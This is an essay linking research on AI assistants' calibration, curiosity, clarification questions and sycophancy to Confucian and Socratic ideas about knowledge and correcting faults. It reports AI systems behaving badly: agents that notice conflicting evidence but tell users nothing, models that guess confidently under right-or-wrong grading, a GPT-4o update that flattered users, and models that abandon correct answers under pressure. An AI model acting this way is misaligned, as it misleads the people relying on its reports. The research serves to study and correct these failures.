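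An assistant can be well calibrated without knowing much. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a model that answers every question wrongly but has zero calibration error because it reports zero confidence each time. They would often prefer such a model to withhold its answers, since some users ignore warnings of low confidence.

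### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Assistants are more often too confident than too doubtful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to both stages of training. They define a "hallucination" as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

In the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, some errors are unavoidable even if the text contains no mistakes. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter birthdays it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

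Such a model can be well calibrated and still state falsehoods. Suppose it has to complete the sentence "She was born on" for a woman it knows nothing about. It can do no better than give each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365. Those probabilities correctly reflect its ignorance, but the reader sees only a single date, with no hint of doubt, and that date is almost certainly wrong.

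Post-training could teach the model to express that uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess, such as a guess at someone's birthday, can only help the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to choose versions that guess.

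On the 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the right answer 20.6 per cent of the time and its GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to mark accordingly. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

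*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence *p* is greater than the stated threshold *t*, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 60 per cent confident can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

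| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic proves that the best test-taker under ordinary grading never abstains, but not that benchmarks made today's assistants overconfident. The people who compare answers during post-training may also prefer confident replies, which would have the same effect. No one has shown that changing the benchmarks would change the models that companies release, though it seems well worth trying.

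A harder problem is that real users almost never state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the harm an error does depends on the case. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm compared with an invented weight limit for a lift. An assistant therefore has to judge how much a mistake would harm the person asking, and it can't learn to do that from a fixed penalty.

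### How well do models in 2026 sort what they know?

In tests that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, stating the penalty made models abstain more, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Models can still have a useful sense of their own ignorance. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of the questions it had previously declined, about 62 per cent of the total. Its right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the new guesses was right. This is only an estimate, because some of its other answers may have changed between the two runs. Of the answers it had chosen to give before, 43 per cent were right. That is much too low for someone who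 wants reliable answers, but the model was usually right about whether it could answer a question.

Newer models do better. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has an index that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index with a score of 33. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the earlier list, at 57 per cent, but came third on the index with 20.

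If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, we can work out how many questions each model got wrong and how many it left unanswered. GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37 per cent and left 6 per cent unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1, which had an accuracy of 67 per cent and a score of 43 in Artificial Analysis' results, was wrong on 24 per cent and left 9 per cent unanswered. Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79 per cent, with 12 per cent wrong and 9 per cent unanswered. Nearly all of the improvement between the two Fable models came from knowing more answers. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains.

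Very small models can look excellent at abstaining. On the list that Fable 5.1 led for accuracy, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. A model can keep it low by declining almost everything, like the model with no Māori, but that wouldn't make it wiser than Fable 5.1.

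### Accuracy without admitted uncertainty

Short factual questions test only a single reply. Halfway through a long task, an agent that searches the web and runs programs may find evidence against its first belief. It then has to notice the problem, investigate it, and tell the user if it can't resolve it. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested these steps separately in *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026).

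The researchers tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. These were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, Nemotron-ToolOrchestra with an eight-billion-parameter model, and Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5. Some tasks came with two contradictory passages. Others came from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three benchmarks of difficult research tasks. The researchers picked questions from these benchmarks on which the model had given a wrong answer from memory and kept that answer when asked again. Each set of conflict questions had a control set.

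The three measures work as follows.

- *Identify* tests whether the agent noticed the problem during its work. A GPT-5 judge reads everything except the final message and looks for a specific conflict, a mistaken belief or a missing fact. The score, called F1, combines how many of the real conflicts the agent noticed with how many of its alarms were justified, so an agent that raises doubts about everything scores badly.
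- *Solve* is the share of noticed problems after which the agent made a new tool call, repeated no earlier call and finished properly. It gives credit for trying, whether or not the answer was right.
- *Escalate* covers only the conflict questions that the agent got wrong. It is the share of these in which the final message told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative answer.

More accurate agents tended to escalate less. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each agent on each benchmark. As accuracy rose, the Escalate rate fell from about 38 per cent to under 10, and the Solve rate fell from about 45 to under 10. On BrowseComp, the small Nemotron agent got 8.3 per cent of the conflict questions right and flagged 41 per cent of its errors, while Claude Code got 55.2 per cent right and flagged none.

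Claude Code noticed most of the conflicts it didn't report. Its Identify score on BrowseComp was 90, which is possible only if it noticed at least 82 per cent of the conflicts. It got about 52 of the 116 conflict questions wrong. Even if it noticed the conflict in every question it got right, it must also have noticed the conflict in about 30 of those it got wrong, and it told the user about none of these.

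The researchers also looked at when the correct answer first came up in runs that ended with a wrong one. Most often it came up in the first tenth of the run, so the agents had apparently come across the right answer early and then dropped it.

Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction asking the agents to consider other conclusions, name any conflict and report remaining doubts. On MoNaCo, GPT-5's Escalate rate rose from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2. Claude Code's rate rose from 13.9 to 60.8 per cent and its accuracy fell from 8.3 to 3.7. So these models can report their doubts when asked, but the instruction doesn't always work as well. On BrowseComp, Claude Code's rate rose only from zero to 3.9 per cent.

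There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Claude Code had only 11 conflict questions on GAIA and got two wrong, so its 50 per cent Escalate rate there represents one of those two answers. The researchers didn't test every model in every harness, so we can't tell whether the model or the harness was responsible. GPT-5 as judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 72 per cent of the final messages they checked. Accurate agents may also resolve the easy conflicts and be left with errors that are harder to recognise, but this can't explain the roughly 30 conflicts that Claude Code noticed and did not report.

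The Escalate measure is also un-Socratic, because a plain "I don't know" earns no credit. The judge looks for a specific disagreement or alternative. This is reasonable for research tasks, since a user can do more with "one source says 1969 and another 1971" than with a general statement of doubt. But an agent that found nothing and said so would count as having failed to escalate. The study therefore shows that accurate agents often fail to report specific conflicts, but it is weaker evidence about whether they admit ignorance in general.

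### Questions with no answer key

All of these measurements depend on somebody having the right answers. We can check a forecast against the next day's weather and a birthday against a register. Socrates mostly asked questions that can't be checked this way, such as what courage is or whether a certain life is worth living. If an assistant says it is 70 per cent sure that a man ought to forgive his brother, nobody can test that figure by collecting a hundred such answers and counting how many were right.

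Expert opinion could serve as the answer key, but the test would then measure how well the model predicts what experts think. Some of the theory already makes a similar substitution. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the range of documents the model learns from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's errors. The newer work by Kalai and colleagues drops the definition and assumes that every plausible statement is either valid or an error. This assumption is harmless for birthdays, but on the question of how to live, the politician whom Socrates examined would probably have passed a test based on what respected Athenians said.

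Calibration also does not measure understanding. The poets in the *Apology* said many fine things and might have scored well on the statements alone, but they could not explain what they meant when Socrates asked. Marchal and colleagues likewise require more of a trustworthy system than competence, including falsifiability. If an assistant states its grounds for a belief, a user can test the belief even when no answer key exists.

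The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues also leaves out what happens after an assistant admits ignorance, since "I don't know" earns zero whether the assistant stops there or helps the user find out. Confucius had no ready knowledge to give the simple man in *Analects* 9.8, but he worked through the question with him. Socrates kept questioning people for the rest of his life. The Solve measure comes closer to this because it credits further investigation, although a single new web search is enough to earn that credit.

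An assistant can at least tell its user what kind of ignorance is involved. If a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home, the assistant may not know the local fees, but she can look them up. Nobody knows how long her father will live, but the assistant can sensibly use statistics to give a probability. More data won't settle how much of her own life she owes him, and a percentage would wrongly suggest that someone had measured the answer.

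## What would it mean for an assistant to love learning?

An assistant that doesn't know something can say so and stop, or try to find out. Confucius called the wish to find out *hao xue*, love of learning, the virtue he most readily claimed for himself. In *Analects* 5.28 he says that any village of ten households has someone as dutiful and trustworthy as he is, but nobody who matches his love of learning. When Duke Ai asks which of the disciples love learning, Confucius names only Yan Hui, who never misdirected his anger, never made the same mistake twice and died young (6.3).

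In *Confucius (Kongzi) on Loving Learning*, Schwitzgebel (2020) concludes that loving learning means loving to discover one's moral faults so as to correct them, though he admits that he would much rather have his own ignored. He bases this on *Analects* 1.14, where Confucius says that the person who loves learning doesn't care about a full belly or a comfortable home, is careful in conduct and speech, and seeks out people who have the Way (the right way to live) in order to be set straight. This is harder than enjoying books. A student once told Schwitzgebel that he loved learning too, and if enjoying books were enough, plenty of students could say the same and it would be odd to call the virtue rare.

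The philosopher Ian Kidd argues that love of learning requires curiosity and inquisitiveness as well as a willingness to be corrected, and several passages in the Analects support him. Confucius says that the official Kong Wenzi earned the title "Cultured" because he was quick, loved learning and wasn't ashamed to ask questions of people below him (5.15). Confucius himself asked about everything when he visited the Grand Temple. Someone took this as proof that he didn't know the rituals, and he replied that asking was itself the ritual (3.15).

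In *Analects* 17.8, Confucius tells Zilu what happens to six good traits without love of learning. In Slingerland's translation, goodness turns into foolishness, wisdom into deviance, trustworthiness into harmful rigidity, uprightness into intolerance, courage into unruliness and resoluteness into wilfulness. *What is up with analects 17.8?* (2014), a post comparing five translations, lists "frivolity" and "dissipation of mind" as alternatives to "deviance". It also compares the passage with Aristotle, who usually names a vice of deficiency as well as one of excess. Confucius names only one vice for each trait, and his remedy is always learning.

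The passage applies quite directly to assistants. Suppose a man writes that his chest has hurt since yesterday and that he is probably worrying about nothing. A kind assistant might reassure him, but one that also wanted to find out what was wrong would ask whether the pain spreads to his arm.

The desire to know that Aristotle attributes to all human beings has a different purpose from the love of learning that Confucius saw in Yan Hui. Aristotle's evidence is the pleasure we take in our senses, above all sight, even when we have no use for what we see (*Metaphysics* 980a21–26), whereas Confucius pointed to how Yan Hui dealt with anger and mistakes. Other ancient writers thought curiosity could be a vice. Plutarch wrote an essay against busybodies who are eager to hear about other people's troubles, and Augustine listed curiosity among the temptations in his *Confessions*.

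### Study and thought

Confucius says that people who learn without thinking will be lost, and that people who think without learning are in danger (2.15). He once went a whole day without food and a whole night without sleep to think, but it did no good, and he decided that he would have done better to study (15.31). Xunzi makes the same point in the opening chapter of his book, *Encouragement to Learning* in D. C. Lau's translation (2010). A day of thinking did him less good than a moment of study, just as standing on tiptoe shows less than climbing a hill. He adds that someone who travels by carriage can cover a thousand miles without becoming a faster runner. He says the gentleman is born no different from other people and is simply "good at making use of things".

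Xunzi criticizes study without thought just as strongly. He says that what the gentleman learns stays in his mind and shows in how he behaves, while what the small man learns travels only the four inches from his ear to his mouth.

Mi interprets this balance as a theory of reflective knowledge. He distinguishes *shi*, information that a person has taken in and remembered, from *zhi*, which a person reaches by reflecting on that information in the right way. This resembles Sosa's distinction between merely having an apt belief and also grasping that it is apt. Mi describes two kinds of reflection, both of which draw on what a person has learned. *Si* looks forward, and involves considering evidence and good examples with a goal in mind. *Xing* looks back, and involves searching one's memory for mistakes, as Confucius's disciple Zengzi did when he examined himself every day on whether he had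 been faithful and sincere and had practised what he was taught (1.4).

Mi offers this partly as an answer to the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who cites psychological experiments to argue that reflection is often very unreliable. Mi replies that skilful reflection may be reliable even if ordinary reflection isn't. That seems fair, though his two directions rest on a handful of short sayings. In one of them, Confucius says that twice would be enough for a minister who thought three times before acting (5.20).

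For a language model, study could correspond to the training data or the documents an assistant looks up, and thought to the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The comparison works well for looking things up. An assistant that reasons at length about when the last train leaves will do worse than one that checks the timetable. An assistant that copies out the first page it finds, without considering whether the page is right, resembles Xunzi's small man.

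Training is not much like study, because the developers choose the text rather than the model. Training also usually ends before anyone uses the assistant, whereas Xunzi says that learning ends only with death. He compares the effect of learning to steaming a straight piece of wood and bending it into a wheel, a shape the wood keeps even after it dries. But a conversation with an assistant normally doesn't change its weights, the internal numbers set in training.

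### Can an assistant learn after its training ends?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that fixed weights are one sign of a larger gap, and that current agents "explore stochastically". These agents try varied actions and take in what they observe as input, but they don't improve a model of the world and then act to improve it further. The paper sets four conditions for a curious agent, based on decades of work in reinforcement learning.

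- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Those predictions improve because of what it observes during the task.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- The improvement outlasts the context, the text the model has in front of it.

They add a fifth condition for open-ended curiosity, which is that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate. Their example is an agent studying a new material. A merely varied agent would generate many hypotheses and test them in any order, while a curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result in the next experiment.

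The conditions are useful because they can be tested. For example, an agent with lasting knowledge should still predict well after its context is cleared, but not after its stored memory is wiped too. The general verdict on current agents is harder to accept. Amayuelas and colleagues allow the predictions to be stored anywhere, including in written notes, and they cite WorldLLM as a system that meets the first four conditions without any change to the weights. They also say that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a model, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that there is none.

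Some of the best evidence on learning through notes comes from an experiment at MIT. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent stayed for thirty hours with no task or reward. Every hour the island and the agent's context reset, but the agent kept its memory files. The agents built towers, invented games and ran experiments. Six of them discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. A file in the workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored, so the experiment can't show that the model would have explored without encouragement.

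The agents did learn. Cloos and colleagues gave the experienced agents and thirteen newcomers an hour on each of four tasks. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, but only two of the newcomers did. All the agents had the same weights, so the difference had to come from the notes. One agent had recorded that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this, its average fell from six towers to two.

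The notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. Its towers were among the lowest in the group until the researchers deleted the entry. Agents rarely deleted anything themselves, but one looked back at its record of fifty juggling catches, realised that the block had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. That is close to what Mi means by looking back, and an agent with a permanent notebook needs to do it routinely.

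By Xunzi's standards, notes like these are more like the carriage than the bent wood. They let an agent go further, but without the file it is back where it started. This limitation matters more for character than for skill. An agent can write down how to climb a hill, but a note that says "be patient" may help it no more than it would help a person. Researchers are working on continual learning, which updates a model's weights over a series of tasks without erasing what it already knew, but Amayuelas and colleagues note that standard methods still separate training from deployment. There is also reason for caution, because an assistant that changed with every conversation would learn from users who flatter or mislead it as well as from those who correct it.

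### Do assistants ask for what they need?

Kong Wenzi's readiness to ask is easier to test than a lasting change of character. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In the simplest, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. From a list of possible questions, it must choose the one whose answer would solve the problem, in this case how many eggs Janet had at first. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91 per cent of school maths problems, but on only 50 per cent of logic puzzles and 42 per cent of planning problems. Some of the gap arises because the maths problems offered between three and four options on average and the others about forty. But the models' scores on the logic puzzles hardly changed when the researchers counted only puzzles that the model could solve with the missing fact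 restored. Knowing how to solve a problem and knowing what to ask about it therefore seem to be different abilities. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

Choosing a question from a list also differs from noticing that one needs to ask. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

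When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the harnesses (the software around the model), but in 26.6 per cent of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so whether an assistant is inquisitive depends partly on its harness.

Agents completed 77 per cent of the fully specified tasks but only 14 per cent of those with no stated goal. When the constraints were missing, they completed as many tasks as when everything was specified, but every completed run broke at least one of the missing constraints. Confucius might have called this resoluteness without love of learning. An agent about to open a protected file could have asked first, though it is a little unfair to blame it for breaking a rule that nobody had told it about.

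Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. The success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent on tasks with a missing goal. It rose only from zero to 3.2 per cent on tasks with missing constraints, mainly because the agents rarely asked. The researchers assumed that users would supply everything that was missing, so these estimates are probably high.

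When an assistant gets clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points in a task and counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the rate was 40 per cent without clarification and 78 per cent when clarification came a tenth of the way through. By three-tenths, the rate had dropped to 50 per cent, a loss of about three-quarters of the benefit. Supplying missing input data stayed useful for longer, but doing so nine-tenths of the way through gave worse results than never supplying it.

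They also let three models question a simulated user at any point during office work, in a hundred sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43 per cent of the way through and Claude 50 per cent. That is much too late to learn what the job is, if office work is like the other tasks in this respect.

### The cost of curiosity

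Simply telling models to ask more doesn't work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to clarify either questioned the user about every request or asked something too vague to help. They propose to train models with a reward for useful questions. If *q* is the user's request, *r* the reply to the model's question and *a* the right answer, the reward compares

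log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) with log *p*(*a* | *q*),

where a separate, unchanging model supplies the probabilities. A question earns credit to the extent that the reply makes the right answer more probable. A further reward teaches the model when to ask at all.

Needless questions waste the user's time and can make the work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks with a simulated user, found that results often levelled off or declined as models asked more questions, partly because the extra replies filled the context with irrelevant material. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's score with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

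An assistant can also sound curious without wanting to know anything. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions that football matches in Brazil have unique social rituals. Asking about the rituals counts as seeking information, but saying "intrigued" and then describing the chanting and dancing doesn't, and the user evidently knows about those already. Xunzi calls it arrogant to answer when nobody has asked and garrulous to go beyond the question, and he compares the gentleman to an echo. That is too strict for an assistant, which ought to mention arm pain to the man with the sore chest even if he never asks about it, but it is a good rule for simple questions, such as one about train times, that don't need a four-paragraph reply.

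Prying is the worst of these harms, and the formula above does nothing to prevent it. The formula measures how much a user's reply improves the answer, but not the harm to the user of giving it, so it would allow the very informative questions that Plutarch's busybody asks. An assistant that asks a billion people about their marriages, debts and illnesses would learn a great deal, and whoever keeps the records would have that information too. Confucius's test in 1.14 is more useful, because the person who loves learning asks in order to act better. An assistant working on a cover letter may need to know why the applicant left her last job, but not whom she lives with, even if that would help it predict her next question.

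## When should an assistant change its answer under criticism?

An assistant that looks things up and asks good questions will still make mistakes. Some users will point them out, and others will object to correct answers. The assistant should change only its wrong answers, but when a user objects, it often doesn't know whether its answer was wrong.

### Confucian teaching on faults

Confucius expected good people to have faults. In *Analects* 1.8 he tells the gentleman not to be afraid to change his ways after doing wrong, and in 15.30 he says that the real mistake is failing to change after making one. In his notes to *Confucius Analects With Traditional Commentaries* (2024), Slingerland quotes another version of 15.30, in which a corrected mistake is like no mistake at all.

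Confucius's disciple Zixia says that the small man always glosses over his mistakes (19.8). Another disciple, Zigong, compares the gentleman's errors to an eclipse of the sun or moon, which everyone sees, and says that everyone looks up to him when he makes amends (19.21). The commentator Huang Kan explains that people see the gentleman's error because he doesn't try to hide it. *The Analects of Confucius* (Eno, 2015) describes Book 19 as a record of what disciples said after Confucius's death, so these sayings may develop his view rather than report it.

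Mencius repeats the eclipse comparison in a story about the king of Qi (2B9). The king had occupied the state of Yan and ignored Mencius's advice to withdraw. When the people of Yan rebelled, the king said he was ashamed to face Mencius. A courtier, Chen Jia, told him not to worry, because even the Duke of Zhou, a model of wisdom, had put his brother in charge of a conquered people, and the brother had rebelled. Chen Jia took this excuse to Mencius, who replied that the gentlemen of old corrected their mistakes, while those of his day persisted in them and made up excuses.

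In 2A8 Mencius praises Zilu for being delighted when told of a fault. He ranks the sage king Shun even higher, because Shun would give up his own way to follow others and gladly learned from them how to do good. Taken alone, this would be bad advice for an assistant, because the assistant would end up agreeing with whoever spoke last.

Xunzi writes in his second chapter that whoever rightly criticises him is his teacher, whoever rightly approves of him is his friend, and whoever flatters him is his enemy. The critic and the supporter both have to be right, so an angry critic deserves no more weight than a polite one. Xunzi adds that the small man keeps flatterers close and honest critics at a distance.

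Xunzi had a definite standard of rightness. According to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people become good only when a teacher's methods, ritual and morality transform them. An assistant answering a factual question has a different standard, such as a calculation, a document or a measurement. In both cases, the standard determines what needs correcting, and the critic's displeasure is at most a sign that something may have gone wrong.

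Most of these sayings are about conduct, so we should be careful about applying them to factual answers. *Analects* 7.31 is a closer case. An official in the state of Chen asked Confucius whether Duke Zhao of Lu had understood ritual, and Confucius said yes. The official later told a disciple that the duke had married a woman of his own clan, which ritual forbade. When Confucius heard this, he said he was fortunate that people were sure to notice his mistakes. Commentators often suspect that he knew about the marriage and was covering for his former ruler. Even so, the official had offered a relevant fact, and Confucius accepted the correction without making excuses.

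### How much should one objection count?

Many objections include no facts, as when a user writes only "I don't think that's right". Even so, such an objection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, provided that users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure of its answer, and that users object to 20 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers like this, 900 are right and draw 180 objections, while 100 are wrong and draw 60. Of the 240 answers that draw an objection, 180 are right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

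*P*(right | objection) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75.

At 75 per cent, the answer is still three times as likely to be right as wrong, so the assistant should keep it for now. But the chance of an error has risen from one in ten to one in four, which is a good reason to redo the calculation or look the fact up. An assistant that gave way to every objection would abandon 180 right answers to get rid of 60 wrong ones.

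If the user then repeats the objection, the assistant learns almost nothing, because people who have objected once tend to repeat themselves whether or not they are right. It would learn more from evidence. The table continues the example with more invented rates, and in the last row the user produces a passage from a reliable reference work that contradicts the answer.

| What the user does | How often, if the answer is right | How often, if it is wrong | Assistant's confidence |
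|---|---|---|---|
| Objects once | 20% | 60% | falls from 90% to 75% |
| Repeats the objection | 90% | 95% | falls from 75% to 74% |
| Quotes a contrary passage | 2% | 40% | falls from 74% to 12% |

An assistant that mistook the repetition for an independent objection would lower its confidence to 50 per cent, and a third objection would lower it to 25. A stubborn user could keep lowering its confidence this way without giving any reason.

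The calculation also depends on calibration, because an overconfident assistant has more reason to doubt its answer than its stated confidence suggests. If the assistant says it is 90 per cent confident but answers like this are right only 70 per cent of the time, one objection should lower its confidence to about 44 per cent.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that real conversations rarely supply numbers like these. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is warranted, and don't assume that models follow it.

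### How training rewards agreement

Post-training can teach an assistant to give objections far more weight than this. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user, as do the models developers train to predict those ratings.

Even a small preference can have a large effect. Suppose a user has made a mistake, one answer agrees with him and another corrects him, and raters choose the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time. In a common method, the model that predicts ratings learns a gap between the two answers' scores equal to log(0.6/0.4). If the assistant has only these two answers to choose from, and training for high scores runs to its optimum, the odds of the agreeable one rise by a factor of

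(0.6/0.4)^(1/*β*),

where *β* measures how strongly training holds the assistant to its starting behaviour. If *β* is 0.1, the factor is about 58. An assistant that used to agree with mistaken users 10 per cent of the time would now agree about 86 per cent of the time. Real training also rewards other things, such as correct answers, and these can keep the effect in check.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had been restraining sycophancy.

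Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users who had tried it and liked it, which Xunzi would have recognised as a mistake.

### What flattery does to people

A user can usually check a flattering answer about a fact, but it is harder to check one that says she behaved well in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues call the second kind of flattery "social sycophancy" in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They measured what share of 11 models' replies explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a side.

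On general requests for advice, people approved 39 per cent of the time and the models much more often. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. When given statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models approved 47 per cent of the time.

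The headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those who got approval rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50 per cent after approving ones.

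People who received flattery rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent better and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. They often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who were told that the advice came from an AI trusted it less, but the advice influenced their judgment just as much.

None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because participants tended to interpret neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. The models, which include GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are also old, and newer ones may flatter less. But the experiments are good evidence that an assistant's approval can affect whether someone apologises. The courtier Chen Jia did the king of Qi a similar disservice by offering him an excuse when the king was already ashamed.

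### Resisting pressure while accepting evidence

Developers should not simply train assistants to stand firm, because an assistant that never changes its answer will also keep its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure two behaviours separately. *Unsupported yielding* is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering new evidence, and *rational updating* is correcting a wrong answer once someone supplies relevant evidence.

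They tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions, obscure people and works, claims to verify, and mathematics. When a model's answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the answer was wrong, the model received a note supporting the right one, labelled either as a reference or as the user's opinion. The table gives average percentages across the four sets of questions.

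| Model | Right at first | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating (reference note) | Rational updating (user's opinion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.6 | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.0 | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9 | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

On average, the two Llama models changed right answers after a mere expression of doubt more often than they changed wrong ones after good evidence. All four models also learned less from the same text when it appeared as the user's opinion. Confucius says that the gentleman doesn't dismiss words because of who said them (15.23).

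The yielding rates look worse than they are, because these models were right only about half the time. With the objection rates from the worked example, a model that is 50 per cent sure of its answer should be only 25 per cent sure after one objection, so changing the answer might be sensible. That doesn't excuse Llama-3.1 for giving up 87 per cent of its right answers to the mathematics problems, where it could have checked its working.

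Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On claim verification, this reduced Llama-3.1's unsupported yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced rational updating by 53.7 points with reference notes and 48.9 with the user's opinion. On the mathematics problems, training it to accept evidence increased updating from reference notes by 15.0 points, but also increased unsupported yielding by 11.7. Training for both goals at once helped, but a trade-off remained in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

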